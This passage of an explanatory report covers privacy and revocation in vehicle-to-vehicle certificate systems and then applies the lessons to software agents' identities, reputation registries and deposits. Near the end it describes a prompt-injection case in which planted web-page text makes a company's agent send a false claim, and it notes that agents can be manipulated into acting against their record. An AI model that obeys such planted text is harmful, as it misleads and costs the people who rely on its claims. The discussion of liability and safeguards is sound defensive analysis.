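| Registration authority | Which vehicle asked for certificates | The certificates, which pass through it encrypted |
| Certificate authority | What each certificate contains | Which vehicle receives it |
| Each of two linkage authorities | One of two secret numbers behind each certificate | The other number |
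| Misbehaviour authority | Reports of suspicious messages | The reported vehicle's long-term credential |

The registration authority also shuffles requests from many vehicles, for example 10,000 at a time, so that their order doesn't reveal which vehicle sent each one. This privacy depends on separate organisations running the bodies. A company that ran both the registration and certificate authorities could match every certificate to its vehicle, and so could two companies that secretly pooled their records.

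### One entry for thousands of certificates

At 20 certificates a week, a car with a three-year supply holds 3,120. Identifying each one in eight bytes would add about 25 kilobytes per car to a revocation list, or 250 megabytes for 10,000 cars. The SCMS avoids this with linkage values, which are numbers in the certificates that look random but follow a hidden pattern.

Each linkage authority starts with a secret random seed for the vehicle. It computes each week's seed from the previous one:

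seed for week *i* = *H*(seed for week *i* − 1),

where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. (The full formula also includes the authority's own identity number.) From the week's seed, the authority derives a number for each of that week's certificates. The certificate authority then combines the two linkage authorities' numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If one number begins 1011 and the other 0110, the linkage value begins 1101.

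To revoke a vehicle from week 40 onward, the misbehaviour authority publishes both of the vehicle's seeds for that week. Any receiver can then compute the vehicle's linkage values for week 40 and every later week, and reject messages that contain them. It can't compute the values for week 39, because that would require reversing *H*, so the driver's earlier journeys stay private. Each revocation entry takes about 40 bytes, so 10,000 entries take about 400 kilobytes.

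The driver loses privacy from then on. If the unit keeps transmitting, anyone with the list can link its messages, even if the only problem was a broken sensor.

### From a false position to a revoked vehicle

Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports its position three metres too far to the left, which on an American road can make it appear to be in the path of oncoming traffic.

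1. Oncoming cars receive collision alerts and detect that something is wrong. Each stores the suspicious messages, adds its own certificate and signature, and encrypts the report for the misbehaviour authority.
2. The report travels through a proxy that hides the reporter's network address. The registration authority shuffles it with other reports, so that the misbehaviour authority can't reconstruct the reporter's route.
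3. The misbehaviour authority looks for patterns. If the reports involve two certificates, it can ask a linkage authority, with help from the certificate authority, whether both belong to one vehicle. The answer can be a plain yes or no.
4. If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke, the certificate authority gives it a reference to the original certificate request. The registration authority uses this to block the vehicle from getting new certificates, without revealing the vehicle's long-term credential.
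5. The linkage authorities supply the current seeds, and the misbehaviour authority signs and publishes them.
6. Roadside units or satellite radio broadcast the list, and passing cars can hand it on to each other.

The misbehaviour authority can therefore exclude a radio unit without learning who owns it. Fining the owner would require a further procedure to link the unit to a person.

European cars also sign their messages, using authorization tickets, the European equivalent of pseudonym certificates. They send reports in the format that ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) defines. But the European system has no linkage authorities, so the American way of linking one attacker's certificates is impossible there, as 5GAA, an association of vehicle and telecoms companies, points out in *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022). A European authority could put an attacker's unit on a deny list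 so that it receives no new tickets, but the unit could keep using those it already has. 5GAA cites a 2019 proposal by Trauernicht and Bißmeyer for revoking all of an attacker's certificates without linkage authorities.

### What operates in 2026

Issuing certificates is the most mature part. The European Union has a common certificate policy and a central list of trusted authorities. Elsewhere, companies sell this service. One of them, AUTOCRYPT (2026), adopted the operating rules for its own V2X root authority in February. According to 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), the United States and Canada had no commonly accepted policy as of July 2025. If two providers don't trust each other's root authorities, their customers' vehicles can't trust each other's messages, so a car could reject a genuine message from an ambulance.

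How a report leads to a penalty is less settled. ETSI published conformance tests for misbehaviour reporting in 2024. USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet* describes a revocation list of devices that have crossed a misbehaviour threshold. But 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) found that the systems then being deployed had no specification for when each remedy applies, and warned that drivers could see the results as unfair.

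It also notes that the cycle from detection to remedy can take a week. An impostor who wants one green light needs less than a minute, so revocation mainly protects against repeat offenders.

The available remedies work at different speeds. If the authorities only stop issuing certificates, a car with three years' supply can keep using them for three years. A revocation list works sooner, but every receiver has to download it, and *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that timely distribution is still difficult in dense traffic. A third option is to store the certificates locked and send activation codes at intervals. A suspended car gets no code, and the authorities can easily reinstate it later. But honest cars need regular codes too. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) suggests that vehicles contact the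 authority at least once a day, which a car in an underground garage may not be able to do.

### One car that looks like twenty

The 20 overlapping certificates make it easy to carry out the Sybil attack described earlier. For example, a hacked unit can fake a traffic jam by signing as 20 stationary cars at once.

An earlier American trial avoided the overlap by giving each certificate its own five-minute period. A car would then need 105,120 certificates a year, or more than 300,000 for three years. Since the average American commutes for less than an hour a day, over 95% would expire unused, and Brecht and colleagues judged the storage too expensive. They accepted a greater risk of Sybil attacks so that each car would need far fewer certificates.

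The same hacked unit could also send 20 false reports about an honest car, which 5GAA calls a slander attack. If the misbehaviour authority only counted reports, it might revoke the honest car's certificates. It could ask a linkage authority whether the reporters' certificates belong to one vehicle, but doing this routinely would weaken reporters' privacy, and some drivers might stop reporting.

Emergency vehicles can follow different rules because an ambulance with its siren on has little anonymity to protect. The SCMS already includes identification certificates, which vehicles use when they need to identify themselves to roadside equipment. Unlike pseudonym certificates, these don't need overlapping validity periods. If an authority put the emergency permission only in identification certificates, and gave each ambulance only one valid certificate at a time, a hacked ambulance could pose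 as only one ambulance. Knowing which ambulance sent a request would also make the audits described earlier easier.

The crew would still need pseudonyms for ordinary driving. The junction's records would also need protection, because an ambulance's route could reveal a patient's address.

### Software agents can change their names

A liar on the road has to buy or hack another certified radio unit to get a second identity. A software agent needs only a new key, which a laptop can generate in a fraction of a second. Its owner can run a thousand copies under one name or give each copy its own. The owner can also keep the name and replace the model behind it, so a record of honest claims may describe software that no longer runs. Hu and Rong warn that even if the model stays the same, another agent can manipulate a well-regarded agent into acting against its record.

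Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that people who can easily change names can still cooperate if newcomers first have to accept worse treatment. Suppose a scheduler saves an established agent two hours on each job, but saves a newcomer nothing on its first ten. An agent that discards a bad name then loses 20 hours, so a lie that saves ten hours is no longer worthwhile. But every honest newcomer loses 20 hours too. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model, no other arrangement could sustain much more cooperation while people remained free to change names.

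They also discussed free pseudonyms that cannot be replaced. An issuer would give each person one pseudonym for a particular community, without being able to tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. This would stop a liar from starting again under a new name while keeping honest members anonymous. For agents, the issuer would have to give one pseudonym to each owner instead of each program, so somebody would have to check each owner's identity once.

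### A registry full of bought reviews

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. One registry records identities, another feedback, and a third is meant to record independent checks of agents' work. The first two went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registry entry on three blockchains up to mid-May.

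| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising a score to 90 out of 100 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

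The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. Shared funding suggests that one person may control the accounts but doesn't prove it, since one company might fund several honest reviewers. Even if all the reviewers were separate people, the ratings would be weak, because at least 98.7% of feedback on each chain included no evidence of a payment or a task.

The registry's own summary is a plain average of scores with almost no upper or lower limit. To move an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ*, an attacker submits a single rating of

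(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can still do so from a new account. They can also sell an agent's identity along with its feedback, because each identity is a transferable token.

Xiong and colleagues recommend medians, proof of a real interaction, and a limit on the influence of each funder rather than each account. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to payments through a network of trust. If honest agents extend a total of $100 of trust to an attacker's group, adding a thousand fake members doesn't increase that total.

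### Deposits from anonymous senders

A deposit can hold an agent to account without revealing its owner. The receiver only needs to know that somebody has locked up money and will lose it if the claim proves false. A liar then can't escape the penalty by dropping its name and taking a new one. The deposit has to be large enough to deter lying, given what the agent could gain and how likely it is to be caught, as the earlier section on audits explains.

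ERC-8004's design allows checkers in the third registry to put up deposits and repeat an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of that registry by mid-May. They also suggest that reviewers put up deposits, which they would lose if a dispute went against them. Like the audits described earlier, deposits work only for claims that somebody can check.

Anonymity can matter for agents too. If a shopping agent uses the same key everywhere, merchants can combine their records of its owner's purchases. If it uses a new key for each merchant, it has to build its reputation again with each one.

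### When somebody hijacks the sender

Suppose a web page contains planted text that makes a company's agent send a false claim, and the receiver loses $500. The receiver could blame the agent, the company that operates it, or whoever wrote the text.

Punishing the agent makes little sense, because it usually has no money of its own and the next copy may have the same weakness. Suspending its key is still worthwhile, because this stops further claims during an investigation. In discussing repairs, 5GAA distinguishes between faulty parts, design errors, hijacked units and deliberate misuse. A broken sensor needs repair in a workshop, but a design error may need an update for every vehicle of that model.

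Whoever wrote the planted text is most to blame, but may be impossible to find. The website's owner may be innocent if a visitor posted the text as a comment.

The operator is a victim, but it chose the model, the tools and the pages the agent could read, and it can reduce the risk and buy insurance. These are good reasons to make the operator compensate the receiver, then try to recover the money from the attacker. A fine is harder to justify if the operator took reasonable precautions, because it would punish bad luck. The receiver should bear part of the loss if it skipped an easy check, such as asking for a signed approval.

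Operators could help investigators by keeping a protected log of what the agent read before it made the claim. The log would include customers' messages, so only an investigator examining a specific incident should have access to it.

### Claims that expose the person they protect

A pseudonym doesn't help much if the message itself identifies someone. If a phone broadcasts "wheelchair user crossing" and only one wheelchair user lives on the street, a neighbour can recognise that person however often the phone changes its certificate. "Child here" is worse, because anyone in range with a receiver can use it to find a child.

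Brecht and colleagues require frequent changes to data that is unique to a vehicle and linked to a location. A disability can't change every five minutes, so the phone should avoid sending it.

Often the receiver needs only an instruction. A wheelchair user at a crossing may need 20 seconds of green instead of 12, and their phone can request 20 seconds without giving a reason. The phone can also send the request privately, because an SCMS roadside unit's certificate can include a key for encrypting messages to that unit. The traffic light then holds the cars at red, and no driver receives any personal information.

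A child between two parked vans is a harder case, because there may be no roadside unit and the approaching car needs a warning at once. The child's phone could broadcast "pedestrian" and leave out the age. Cars would then have to treat every hidden pedestrian as someone who might run into the road, which would slow traffic somewhat more. A passing car that sees the child could send the warning instead, so the child's phone reveals nothing.

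Vaguer claims are also harder to check, since someone who needs only 12 seconds could ask for 20. But that person would gain very little and delay drivers by eight seconds, so limiting extensions seems better than requiring proof of disability.

### Measuring revocation and tracking

Revocation needs an end-to-end test. A team could send false messages from a certified unit on a closed road and measure how long it takes for 95% of receivers to ignore the unit. Revocation within an hour could stop a saboteur who planned to attack all day, but if it took a week, junctions would have to depend mainly on limits and local checks.

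The team should also send coordinated false reports about honest vehicles whose owners have agreed to take part. Even if the authorities wrongly revoked only 0.01% of 300 million vehicles in a year, 30,000 honest drivers would lose their certificates, three times the 10,000 entries that every SCMS unit must be able to store. Under the 2018 design, each driver would also need their unit set up again from scratch. Operators should therefore publish how many revocations they reverse and how long each reversal takes.

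To test how much privacy extra certificates provide, researchers could place receivers at a city's junctions and try to follow volunteers whose cars hold one, five or 20 certificates a week. If they could follow most cars equally well in all three groups, the overlapping certificates would add a risk of Sybil attacks for little privacy, and designers should issue fewer. If 20 certificates prevented most tracking and one did not, private cars should keep all 20, and authorities should focus on revoking certificates faster.
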